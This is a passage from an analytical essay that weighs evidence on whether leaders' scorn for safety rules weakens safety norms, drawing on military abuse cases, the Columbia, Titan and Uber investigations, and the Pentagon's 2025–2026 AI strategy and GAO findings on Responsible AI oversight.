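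Superiors' failure to punish abuse may have mattered more than what they wrote. In a foreword to a Human Rights First report on deaths in US custody, the retired Navy lawyer John Hutson noted that nobody above the rank of major who was responsible for detention or interrogation had faced charges over a death linked to torture or abuse. The heaviest sentence for a torture-related death was five months in jail. Another foreword blames generals, colonels and majors for allowing cruelty to become common practice. An interrogator who knew about those sentences could have inferred from them, without any email, how seriously the Army took its rules.

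Commanders have also urged restraint before battle. As Marines prepared to advance through Nasiriya in 2003, Major General Jim Mattis told them that "Our fight is not with the Iraqi people" or with soldiers who chose to surrender, as the Marine Corps Association's *Narratives of Nasiriya* recounts. Three years later, only 38% of the Marines in the Army's survey agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Many of them had probably never served under Mattis, and the war had changed a great deal. Still, his speech evidently did not establish lasting respect for noncombatants among later Marines, and there is no strong reason to think that a speech against restraint would have a longer effect unless commanders repeated it.

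Some military lawyers are more worried than this record suggests. Geoffrey Corn, a retired Army lawyer and former senior adviser to the Army on the law of war, discussed the Quantico speeches on the radio programme *On Point*. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), which Corn advises, summarises his view in the title *Trump-Hegseth messaging will have ‘corrosive effect’ on commitment to rule of law*. Just Security's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos* (2026) similarly argues that contempt for the law of war makes harm to civilians more likely, but it also blames cuts to the offices meant to prevent such harm.

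Both are expert judgements, and neither is backed by measurements of what troops did after hearing the speeches. They still deserve some weight, because a lawyer who has spent years advising commanders knows how much of the law of war depends on officers choosing to ask for legal advice. An anonymous survey of privates would not detect a drop in those requests.

Other evidence suggests that soldiers respond to training and to the leaders closest to them, which should protect a well-led unit from the influence of a politician's remarks. The brigade that Warner and colleagues studied improved during a hard deployment, in an army where most soldiers had been unwilling to report a comrade. But its general supported the rules, and every sergeant read out a script that supported them too. None of these researchers studied a unit whose senior leaders mocked the rules while its sergeants kept teaching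 them, so the belief that trained units follow their rules whatever politicians say is also a judgement. It is more plausible when a unit's commanders ignore the mockery than when they need the politician's approval for their next promotion.

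## Accident investigations and what they found about leaders

At OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, the chief executive boasted of breaking rules while staff kept defending them, a combination missing from the military studies. The US Coast Guard used internal records and testimony to trace what happened to those staff. Investigators had similar access to NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and to Uber after one of its automated test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found serious failings in how all three organisations handled safety, but it is much harder to establish whether leaders' words caused those failings.

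### Columbia: a slogan and a shrinking budget

A piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during its launch in January 2003. NASA could ask the military to photograph a shuttle in orbit, and its engineers and managers made three requests for pictures. According to Spaceflight Now, the first went to a manager named Hale, who knew how to arrange for the pictures and agreed to explore the possibility. NASA never obtained any pictures. Investigators also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

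Daniel Goldin ran NASA from 1992 to 2001 under the motto "faster, better, cheaper". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes a talk he gave in 1994. Goldin complained that whenever he asked for budget cuts, people told him the cuts would affect the shuttle's safety, and he said, "I think that's a bunch of crap."

Goldin denied any trade-off between cost and safety, so this isn't quite a trade-off claim. But he was contemptuous of the objection, and an engineer who heard him might have become just as reluctant to raise it.

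Others at NASA came closer to claiming a trade-off. In 1991, before Goldin arrived, the agency set out to cut shuttle costs, partly because of a perception that inspections added after the Challenger disaster had bloated the safety programme. In 1995 a committee led by the space flight veteran Christopher Kraft called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and proposed shrinking the safety organisation "without reducing safety". An independent panel that advised NASA on safety replied that the committee had treated people with honest reservations as partners in a "safety shield" conspiracy.

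Budget and staff cuts could also explain any effect these words seem to have had. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. Its workforce, including contractors, fell by about 15,000 between 1991 and 2002, to 17,462. About 7,000 of those jobs had gone by around the time of Goldin's remark, so the remark can't have started the decline, though he ordered many of the later cuts.

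Staff noticed the motto, which SpaceRef describes as a top-down mantra that people discussed at the coffee bar. In March 2000 a review team reported that the shuttle workforce had received "a conflicting message". This is the most direct evidence of what leaders conveyed to workers, but the team attributed the message to an emphasis on cutting costs and staff and to pressure for more flights. Leaders may have expressed that emphasis in speeches, but workers could also see the staff cuts for themselves.

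By then Goldin had changed his position. He had set up the review team, and in 1999 he had warned the White House that the budget for shuttle upgrades was too small for significant safety improvements. NASA soon stopped the job cuts and began hiring. Goldin left in November 2001, fourteen months before the accident. The production pressure on managers in 2003 came largely from a deadline that the board considered artificial, for delivering Node 2, a part of the International Space Station.

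The link between Goldin's remark and the missing pictures is therefore an inference. Goldin's scorn might have taught managers to discount objections. But the board found that inadequate concern about deviations, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure all predated Challenger, which was years before his motto. The engineers who asked for pictures were also still acting as careful engineers should. Reviewers of NASA's return to flight after Columbia wrote, in a report carried by SpaceRef, that much of the workforce "got it" and that some people always had. They found the shortfalls mainly among leaders and managers. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* similarly blames barriers that stifled professional disagreement and an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules. On this evidence, safety norms among working engineers partly survived the 1990s,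 but the engineers could not make their managers act.

### Titan: a chief executive who fired his critics

Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive, attacked safety rules much more openly than Goldin had. In a 2021 interview he said of his submersible, the Titan, "I've broken some rules to make this." In 2022 he told a conference, "If you're not breaking things, you're not innovating." He also claimed that classification societies, which certify vessels, impeded innovation. *OceanGate Titan*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, collects these remarks and reprints much of the Coast Guard's analysis. The Titan imploded in June 2023 while descending to the Titanic, killing Rush and four others.

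The clearest record of how Rush treated objections is the transcript of a meeting that OceanGate recorded on 19 January 2018, an exhibit in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, had just written a damning inspection report on the Titan's first hull. Rush agreed that the company had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but said that Lochridge's idea of the correct way was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. He added that he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired Lochridge soon afterwards and gave him ten minutes to clear his desk.

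The Coast Guard concluded that Lochridge's firing was a warning to the remaining senior staff to keep opposing views to themselves. This inference is well supported, because employees felt that raising concerns could endanger their careers. It is less clear that Rush's rhetoric mattered. The firing would have frightened Lochridge's colleagues even if Rush had publicly praised safety rules. Rush's public boasts also came three and four years later, so they can't explain the silence that followed the firing.

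An incident in 2022 gives better evidence that Rush's outlook had spread to other managers. Passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan neared the surface, and a contractor reported their concerns and her own to an OceanGate director. According to the Coast Guard's account in Aerossurance, the director told her that she had "a bad attitude" and lacked "an explorer mindset", and added that "we're innovative and we're cowboys". The company sent her home before her contract ended. The director was using the language Rush used in public, and may have believed it or only known that Rush liked to hear it. Either way, the director could use it as a ready excuse to ignore her concerns.

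Crews also departed from procedure that summer. After the Titan became entangled in the wreck, the surface team ordered it to return, but those aboard got free and continued the tour. Four days later, a pilot discovered during a dive that the thruster controls worked in reverse, compensated, and did not report the fault to the mission director. Weakened norms could explain this conduct, but so could poor training, since the man at the controls during the entanglement was an expert on the Titanic and not a qualified pilot.

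Rush made many of the most dangerous decisions at OceanGate himself, so they required no change in anyone else's norms. He chose to secure the Titan's 3,500-pound forward dome with four bolts instead of 18 "because it took less time", and ignored his director of engineering's concerns. During a 2021 expedition, the bolts sheared and the dome fell off while the crew was hoisting the vessel aboard its ship. Rush was also the main pilot, and several employees regarded him as the safety officer.

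Some staff continued to resist Rush. In May 2021 the Titan's pilot reported a fault in the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the cabin and asked to surface. Rush refused until the director of engineering persuaded him. Lochridge took his complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety, and later told GeekWire, "They let us down."

OceanGate was also running out of money. Contractors and volunteers replaced full-time employees, and by 2023 the company was asking staff to go without pay for a time. A former director of engineering testified that these pressures had severely undermined safety standards that were already low. Most of the eight primary contributing factors listed by the Coast Guard concern how OceanGate designed, tested, monitored and maintained the hull. The list includes the use of firings to deter complaints but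 not Rush's attacks on rules.

Aerossurance cautions against treating OceanGate as typical. The company had about 30 people. Rush worked alongside them as a pilot, and there was hardly anyone between him and the crew. The consultancy expects the chief executive of a larger, more conventional company to have less influence and meet more organised resistance. Its only evidence is an anecdote, but the argument is consistent with Zohar and Luria's finding that top managers influence factory workers through the workers' supervisors.

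### Uber: an automated car with one operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an AI system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the operator to take over. The operator's phone was streaming a television show,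 and she looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

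Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving. The problem could evidently be solved, which suggests that Uber had not treated it as urgent, though the companies may still have been sincere about their reasons.

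Less than five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise was using two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had given operators a tablet that simplified the monitoring, but the NTSB still found that removing the second operator left the remaining one with more to do and removed a safeguard.

Uber's policy was to dismiss operators who used a phone while driving, but managers rarely checked the videos from the cameras inside the cars. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, never received a reprimand, and earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017. In terms of the earlier worked example, the penalty *S* was large, but the chance of punishment *p* was close to zero. An operator could learn this from experience, without hearing any leader belittle the rule.

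The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and held that three failings at Uber contributed: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against people's tendency to stop watching an automated system. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". But its evidence for a poor culture consisted largely of the same failings, along with a shortage of staff trained in safety management. This is close to circular, because the missing oversight is treated as both evidence of the poor culture and a result of it. None of the findings concerns anything a leader said. The investigation documents weak management well, but it can't show whether leaders' attitudes produced it.

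Kroll and colleagues are more critical of the emphasis on the operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. They call her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, and argue that people make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they aren't in control. The NTSB accepted that long distraction is a typical effect of automation, but found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They can both be right, since this operator could have prevented the death and Uber could have predicted that one of its 254 operators in Tempe would eventually not be watching.

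### Working backwards from a disaster

Investigators study firms that have had disasters, so they can't tell how common leaders like Rush are at other firms. Suppose that 1,000 firms do dangerous work and leaders at 400 of them scorn safety rules. If the scorn has no effect and 1% of each group has a disaster, investigators will visit ten firms and find scornful leaders at four. Their reports on those four will contain damning quotations, even though the scorn didn't cause the disasters.

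If scorn instead doubled the risk, investigators would find it at eight of 14 firms. Three reports are too few to distinguish a share of 57% from one of 40%. Even with all 14, a reader would need to know how many firms without disasters had scornful leaders. Fortune's comparison of Uber with Cruise helps a little, but it covers only one other firm and concerns staffing, not what leaders said.

A disaster may also occur when safety has not declined. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that the shuttle's reliability was between 97% and 99%. Columbia was lost on the 88th flight after the Challenger disaster. Even at 99% reliability, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 88 flights was 1 − 0.99⁸⁸, or about 59%. NASA was therefore more likely than not to lose a shuttle, even if nothing its leaders said or did in the 1990s made flying more dangerous.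 The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had other evidence that safety was eroding, such as the review team's warnings in 2000, but the accident itself adds little to that evidence.

Hindsight is another problem. Kroll and colleagues argue that closer study of disasters shows that people knew of the risks beforehand and failed to act. But engineers in dangerous work raise many concerns, and most are not followed by a disaster. To judge NASA's managers fairly, one would want to know how many equally worrying reports preceded the 87 flights that returned safely.

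Warnings given before an accident are more convincing than explanations given afterwards, because hindsight can't have shaped them. In 1990 a committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine wrote that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years, and probably before the space station was complete. In March 2018 the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, warned Rush that his approach could have "catastrophic" results. But the committee based its warning on statistics about the shuttle's reliability, and the society based its warning on OceanGate's departure from the standards the rest of its industry followed. The warnings therefore support the view that unreliable vehicles and missing checks are dangerous, which few people doubt, but they don't show that staff skip checks because of how a leader talks.

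Investigators also choose how far back to look for causes. The Columbia board warned that an inquiry which stops at a broken part or a worker's mistake leads to fixes that are too narrow. Members of Congress had told the board that the country needed a broad examination of human space flight, according to Spaceflight Now. A broad inquiry is sensible if the aim is to prevent the next accident. But almost any large organisation has tight budgets, late projects and a manager who once dismissed a complaint, so investigators who look for such causes will usually find some.

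### Culture as something to install

Kroll and colleagues draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl, Challenger and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, so their conclusions have the same weakness. They note, for example, that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", and that the former employee Frances Haugen testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls. The name is consistent with her testimony, but it may have had no influence on how anyone treated the research.

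Their warning about safety culture relies less on counting disasters. Following the scholar Susan Silbey, they argue that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that an organisation can install. They think an organisation's culture comes from its history, and that culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when that is necessary for safety. The junior pilot's decision stands only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

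OceanGate had many of the usual components of a safety program. Its 155-page health and safety manual provided for a director of safety, but the Coast Guard could not identify anyone who held the post. The manual also required the company to cancel a dive after three "strikes" for significant safety problems, and investigators found no dive cancelled for this reason. Rush had even hired Lochridge to be cautious. Lochridge's dissent was authentic, but he had no protection from retaliation. Kroll and colleagues observe that an official critic without independence, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic.

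If issuing a manual can't create a safety culture, a speech alone probably can't destroy a well-established one. A scholar whom the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes on NASA's culture wrote that norms "bounce back into shape after being stretched or bent". Dangerous practices can also return, as some did at NASA after Challenger. OceanGate, by contrast, was young and small, and Rush could dismiss or outlast anyone who defended stricter norms. The head of a large agency would need much longer to replace everyone who defended them, and would also need control over hiring and budgets.

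The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. By Kroll and colleagues' reasoning, such a system could turn into paperwork if managers did not want to use it. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Those changes would make the cars safer even if nobody at the company changed how they thought about safety, but only as long as its leaders were willing to pay for them.

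## Military AI at the Pentagon, 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth can replace senior officers, move money and rewrite policy, and in 2025 and 2026 he did all three while mocking several kinds of restraint. He leads about three million people, too many to deal with his critics one at a time, as Stockton Rush did at OceanGate. The order of events helps a little to separate the effects of his words from those of his other acts, because a speech can't have caused what came before it.

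| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The deputy secretary of defence issues the Responsible AI tenets |
| 2023 | The department authorises ten Responsible AI posts and sets up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence |
| Late 2024 | The Responsible AI Working Council stops meeting |
| January 2025 | Hegseth takes office; the Civilian Protection Center has 40 staff |
| June to August 2025 | GAO surveys officials about ten AI projects |
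| August 2025 | The council starts meeting again |
| 30 September 2025 | Hegseth speaks at Quantico |
| End of 2025 | The Civilian Protection Center has nine staff |
| January 2026 | Hegseth issues the AI strategy and presents it at SpaceX |
| February 2026 | Seven of the ten Responsible AI posts are empty; a US attack hits a school in Minab, Iran |
| 2 March 2026 | Hegseth complains again about "stupid rules of engagement" |
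| October 2026 | GAO publishes its findings |

A memorandum lists the Responsible AI tenets, six principles for how the department should develop and use AI. The council brings together the offices that apply them.

### The Quantico speech

Hegseth was already talking this way before Quantico. In early September 2025 he said that the department's new name reflected "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. US forces attacked boats in the Caribbean three times that month, killing people the administration called narco-terrorists. Just Security considers the attacks unlawful. But they are weak evidence about norms among the troops, because the administration itself chose to use force.

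Most soldiers know the rules of engagement from a pocket card that condenses a chain of longer orders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a standing document, and as many as nine levels of command then adapt it to their own missions. The rules reflect national policy and conditions on the ground as well as the law of war, so an administration can lawfully loosen many of them. Hegseth may believe that his predecessors made the rules much tighter than the law requires. But in his Quantico speech he didn't say which rules he found stupid, so soldiers who watched it could not tell whether he meant limits that politicians had chosen or limits that the Geneva Conventions impose.

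The speech did not change the text on any card. But the four-star commanders who issue the rules for each region were in the audience, and in operations they answer only to Hegseth and the president. A commander who wanted to keep the job might make the next set of rules more permissive, and Hegseth's scorn would then affect the orders troops receive. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the detailed rules are in a classified appendix.

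Other parts of the speech could change what officers expect to happen if they make mistakes. Hegseth said that "earnest mistakes" should not affect leaders' entire careers, and ordered changes to how long adverse information stays on their records, according to the transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also promised to cut mandatory training drastically, without listing the courses. If the cuts include lessons on the law of war, they could affect conduct, since soldiers in Iraq reported better conduct after ethics training. He did set some limits, such as allowing drill sergeants to put their hands on recruits but not to "be reckless or violate the law".

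Soldiers could also draw conclusions from what Hegseth did before he took office. As a television host, he lobbied for Matthew Golsteyn, a former Special Forces major who faced a possible court martial for killing a suspected insurgent, and President Trump pardoned Golsteyn. Anyone who remembers the pardon may expect lighter punishment for a similar killing, regardless of the speech.

Bowman reports that Hegseth ordered the whole force to watch or read the speech by the end of October, and commanders had to certify in writing that their troops had done so. The same order included new policy memorandums on fitness, grooming and readiness, so troops received the speech and the rule changes together.

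The officers' silence at Quantico is weak evidence of what they thought. Before the cameras came on, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them to behave as the chiefs do at a State of the Union address, where they show no emotion. An officer who disliked the speech couldn't tell whether the officers sitting nearby disliked it too. Kuran argues that a group in this situation can go along with something most of its members oppose.

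### A close reading of the January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's strategy memorandum sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, is meant to produce AI agents that help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Another, Open Arsenal, aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month and had six months to give a first demonstration. Hegseth also told every service and command to choose at least three more projects to follow soon after. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees AI across the department, is to rank these by speed and impact.

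These rankings could easily influence staff more than Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. He ordered measures of deployment speed, usage, mission impact and the objectivity of models, but no separate measure of errors or near misses. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A system that picked the wrong targets would presumably score badly for impact. But an office gets no obvious credit when its testers catch a fault before anyone uses the system, and the resulting delay counts against it.

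Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. If installing a model on a classified network and getting security approval takes 20 days, and the engineer's test takes another 14, the model would be four days late. The engineer could run the test alongside the other work, cut it to ten days, or let people use the model before the test ends. An engineer could make any of these choices without contempt for testing, or even without having heard the speech. The engineer would face the same choice with every new release, and an office that compromises on testing once has a precedent for the next model.

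The memorandum is ambiguous about testing. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", and hiring, among other things. Taken literally, this means removing whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of testers, which would be good for safety. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the policies in the way. Staff could therefore cite the passage to justify either hiring more testers or skipping tests.

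Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to waive non-statutory requirements. It could presumably waive the department's ethical principles for AI and the Responsible AI tenets, since both came from memorandums, but it could not release the United States from the Geneva Conventions. The strategy does not mention or repeal the tenets, but Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. An official who wants to apply the tenets can therefore argue that they are still in force, though a colleague can reply that they may not be for long. A list of the board's waivers would show more about the strategy's effect on safety than any of the speeches.

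Hegseth was blunter when he presented the strategy in Texas. According to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said, "You want to block? You can work somewhere else," and praised Elon Musk's advice to "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell". Lopez's news article for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, left out the threat but said that Hegseth wanted to eliminate "naysayers", a word he hadn't used. Staff who read only the article would have learned less about the risk to their jobs, but might have come away with an even more dismissive view of people who raise objections.

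In the speech, Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The older tenets stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. The new definition's security and legal requirements overlap with these tenets, but an office could meet the definition, at least on paper, without monitoring how a system performs after deployment.

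The strategy also requires the department's contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add the wording. A supplier that accepts this can't forbid a use that the law permits. The department was in dispute with Anthropic over the limits it places on the use of its model Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. On 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The dispute may have taught other suppliers, and some Pentagon staff, that insisting on limits can lead to penalties. But they would have learned this from the penalty Anthropic received, so the dispute isn't evidence that rhetoric alone changes norms.

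### The department's case

Hegseth argues that caution can also get people killed, because American troops will die if a committee takes a year to approve a system and an adversary fields better AI first. His complaint about committees has some support from GAO auditors, who found that the department's Responsible AI council had gone months without meeting and had no charter. In the SpaceX speech, Hegseth abolished three other councils, all concerned with innovation.

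He also has an argument that faster updates are safer. The strategy describes commercial models as "becoming smarter and more robust every day". If so, an office that keeps an old model because nobody has tested the new one may be using the less reliable model. This is a good argument for testing quickly but a weaker one for skipping the test, because a model that is better in general may be worse at telling a rocket launcher from a water tank, and the office won't know without testing it.

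Hegseth prefers to learn by giving systems to operators, "gathering feedback within days not years", and accepting failures along the way. SpaceX has learned a lot from rockets that exploded with nobody on board, but failures in a targeting system may harm civilians who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Engineers also know at once when a rocket has exploded, whereas an analyst may not learn for months, if ever, that a building the software marked as a barracks was something else.

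The department's most important reassurance is that its use of AI must stay within the law. This does constrain it, because the law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions against harming civilians. But the law sets no maximum error rate for target-recognition software and no minimum testing period. Without tests and monitoring, commanders can't know how often the software is wrong, so they can't judge which precautions are feasible. Even an official who cares only about legality therefore has reason to keep much of the practices recommended in the tenets.

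Hegseth does support some testing. He said that from the 2028 budget onwards, the officials who buy weapons would set aside money for integrating and testing new technology in existing systems. Officials also told GAO that the AI office's policy branch compares AI projects with existing rules to look for gaps and for problems with safety or performance. A programme manager who wanted to protect a test could cite both, though they are less memorable than being told to work somewhere else.

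### What GAO found about ten AI projects

GAO surveyed ten officials, each from a different part of the department, about one AI project each. The projects included tools that identify battlefield targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Eisner reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage.

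Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. The six offices may have more dangerous systems, or they may have looked harder for risks, so their answers may be less worrying than they sound. The answers about oversight were also better than those about requirements. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

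GAO published these results nine months after the strategy, but they don't show its effects. EconoTimes reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before the speeches at Quantico and SpaceX, so neither speech can explain the four unaligned projects. Hegseth's earlier remarks could have played some part, since he had been in office for more than four months by June and his views were publicly known. No comparable survey from before his arrival exists to test that.

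The survey is therefore more useful as a baseline for the strategy than as evidence of its effects. GAO could ask the same questions again, but ten projects are too few to detect anything less than a very large decline. If it surveyed the same ten, the number whose requirements were not aligned would have to rise from four to all ten before a researcher could rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. A rise to nine, with five projects getting worse and none improving, would not meet that standard. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time. The ten are also a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalising from them.

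The tenets were never binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told Eisner, adding that it isn't a department instruction. An official can therefore ignore the tenets without breaking a rule or changing their mind about safety. Some officials also described practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and that the Air Force found its suppliers' proprietary models too opaque. These obstacles would have existed even if the secretary had praised the tenets.

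The empty posts are just as hard to attribute to rhetoric. A count on a single date doesn't show whether seven people left or the seven jobs were never filled. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the AI office was restructuring. In 2025 the department also shed about 78,000 civilian positions, roughly 10% of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Hegseth defended those cuts as streamlining, and AI oversight could have suffered along with the department's other work.

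Some of the weakness predates Hegseth's tenure. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and it still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. The Department of War Office of Inspector General found in November 2024 that the AI office still had work to do on strategy and policy to ensure effective governance. Officials said that the Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024 because of other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council resumed meeting under Hegseth, a month before Quantico.

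The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October, eight days after the report came out. That is too soon to tell whether the agreement was sincere. An office that does not expect to fill its posts again can accept such recommendations without giving anything up, so the number of people it hires in 2027 will be better evidence of sincerity than its email to GAO.

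### A comparison that could separate words from metrics

The way Hegseth introduced the strategy could help a researcher with access to test records separate the effect of his rhetoric from that of the monthly reports on deployment speed. People throughout the department could hear the SpaceX speech, but the reports began with the seven Pace-Setting Projects. If testing fell in those projects and held steady elsewhere, the reports would be the likelier cause. If it fell just as much in offices with no new metrics and no deadline, the rhetoric would be more plausible.

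The comparison would still have problems. Hegseth did not choose the seven projects at random, and their leaders may already have disliked lengthy testing. He also said that the speed measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department, so they may have applied to only some offices for just a short time. Offices without the new metrics might also have cut their tests in anticipation of them.

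A researcher who counted errors instead of tests would have to allow for growing use. About 80,000 staff were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, and the number then rose sharply, although fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If ten times as many people use a tool, a tenfold rise in mistakes may mean only that its reliability has not changed.

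### Civilian protection and the Minab school

The department has cut its civilian protection staff much more deeply than its civilian workforce as a whole, which shrank by 10%. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff to reduce civilian casualties and assesses harm after strikes, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (seven civilians and two members of the military). Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, took the figures from an unreleased Pentagon report, and two serving officials confirmed that the centre was still that small in July 2026. The centre's much larger cut looks like a decision about civilian protection rather than a side effect of saving money.

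Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the department pushed him out, told Turse that its remaining work has "little to no influence" on operations. He has reason to be bitter, but his view fits the numbers. Before the cuts the centre had given basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and elsewhere. The department also scrapped its database of civilian harm. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could help nine people get through more reports, but it wouldn't ensure that commanders read them.

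Hegseth weakened other safeguards too. He replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that were supposed to limit harm during operations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). These changes could affect even targeting analysts who never heard either speech, by leaving them with fewer people to consult when they are unsure whether a building is a school.

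Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep the programme for reducing civilian harm, and he cut it anyway (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). He had made his scorn for restraint known on television long before he became secretary, but it had evidently not persuaded these officers. They gave their advice before the cut, however, so it may not show what they thought after Quantico. Officers willing to contradict him early in 2025 might be less willing after watching him dismiss their colleagues.

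The officers' advice also shows that a norm can survive and still have little effect. They valued civilian protection and said so to the one person who could save the programme, but he still cut it. NASA's engineers were in a similar position when they asked for pictures of Columbia. A 2025 survey of senior officers might have found strong support for protecting civilians while the people who did that work were losing their jobs. The department may still restore part of the programme, but Rose and Allam attribute that prospect to the backlash against civilian deaths.

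Rose and Allam report that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. That does not establish that the cuts or the rhetoric caused the deaths, because the United States also went to war with Iran in 2026, and more strikes would kill more civilians under any rules. To detect an effect of weaker safeguards, a researcher would need to compare deaths per strike before and after the cuts and account for the share of strikes in towns.

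The deadliest case Turse describes is the US attack in February 2026 on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The death toll does not show why the school was hit or whether an AI system was involved. An analyst could have relied on an old map, software could have misread an image, or a weapon could have missed its intended target. If the map was out of date, the error might not have involved AI, and any failure to check the map may or may not have been connected to Hegseth. His remark about "stupid rules of engagement" on 2 March cannot have contributed, because it came after the attack.

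Officials told Turse that the Civilian Protection Center's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate incidents as serious as Minab. Other investigators may still establish what happened there. It will be harder to find out whether such mistakes became more common after the speeches, because the department scrapped the database that held the records of earlier ones.

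## Companies that build and deploy AI

Private companies build the models that Hegseth wants in use at the Pentagon within 30 days of release. Nobody seems to have measured how these companies' staff respond when a leader attacks safety rules. In the closest study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who work with generative AI take more precautions where leaders have said they are committed to using it responsibly.

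### What product managers reported

Product managers set priorities for the engineers and designers who build a product, and can often influence whether a test is run before launch. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the technology industry. They also surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries.

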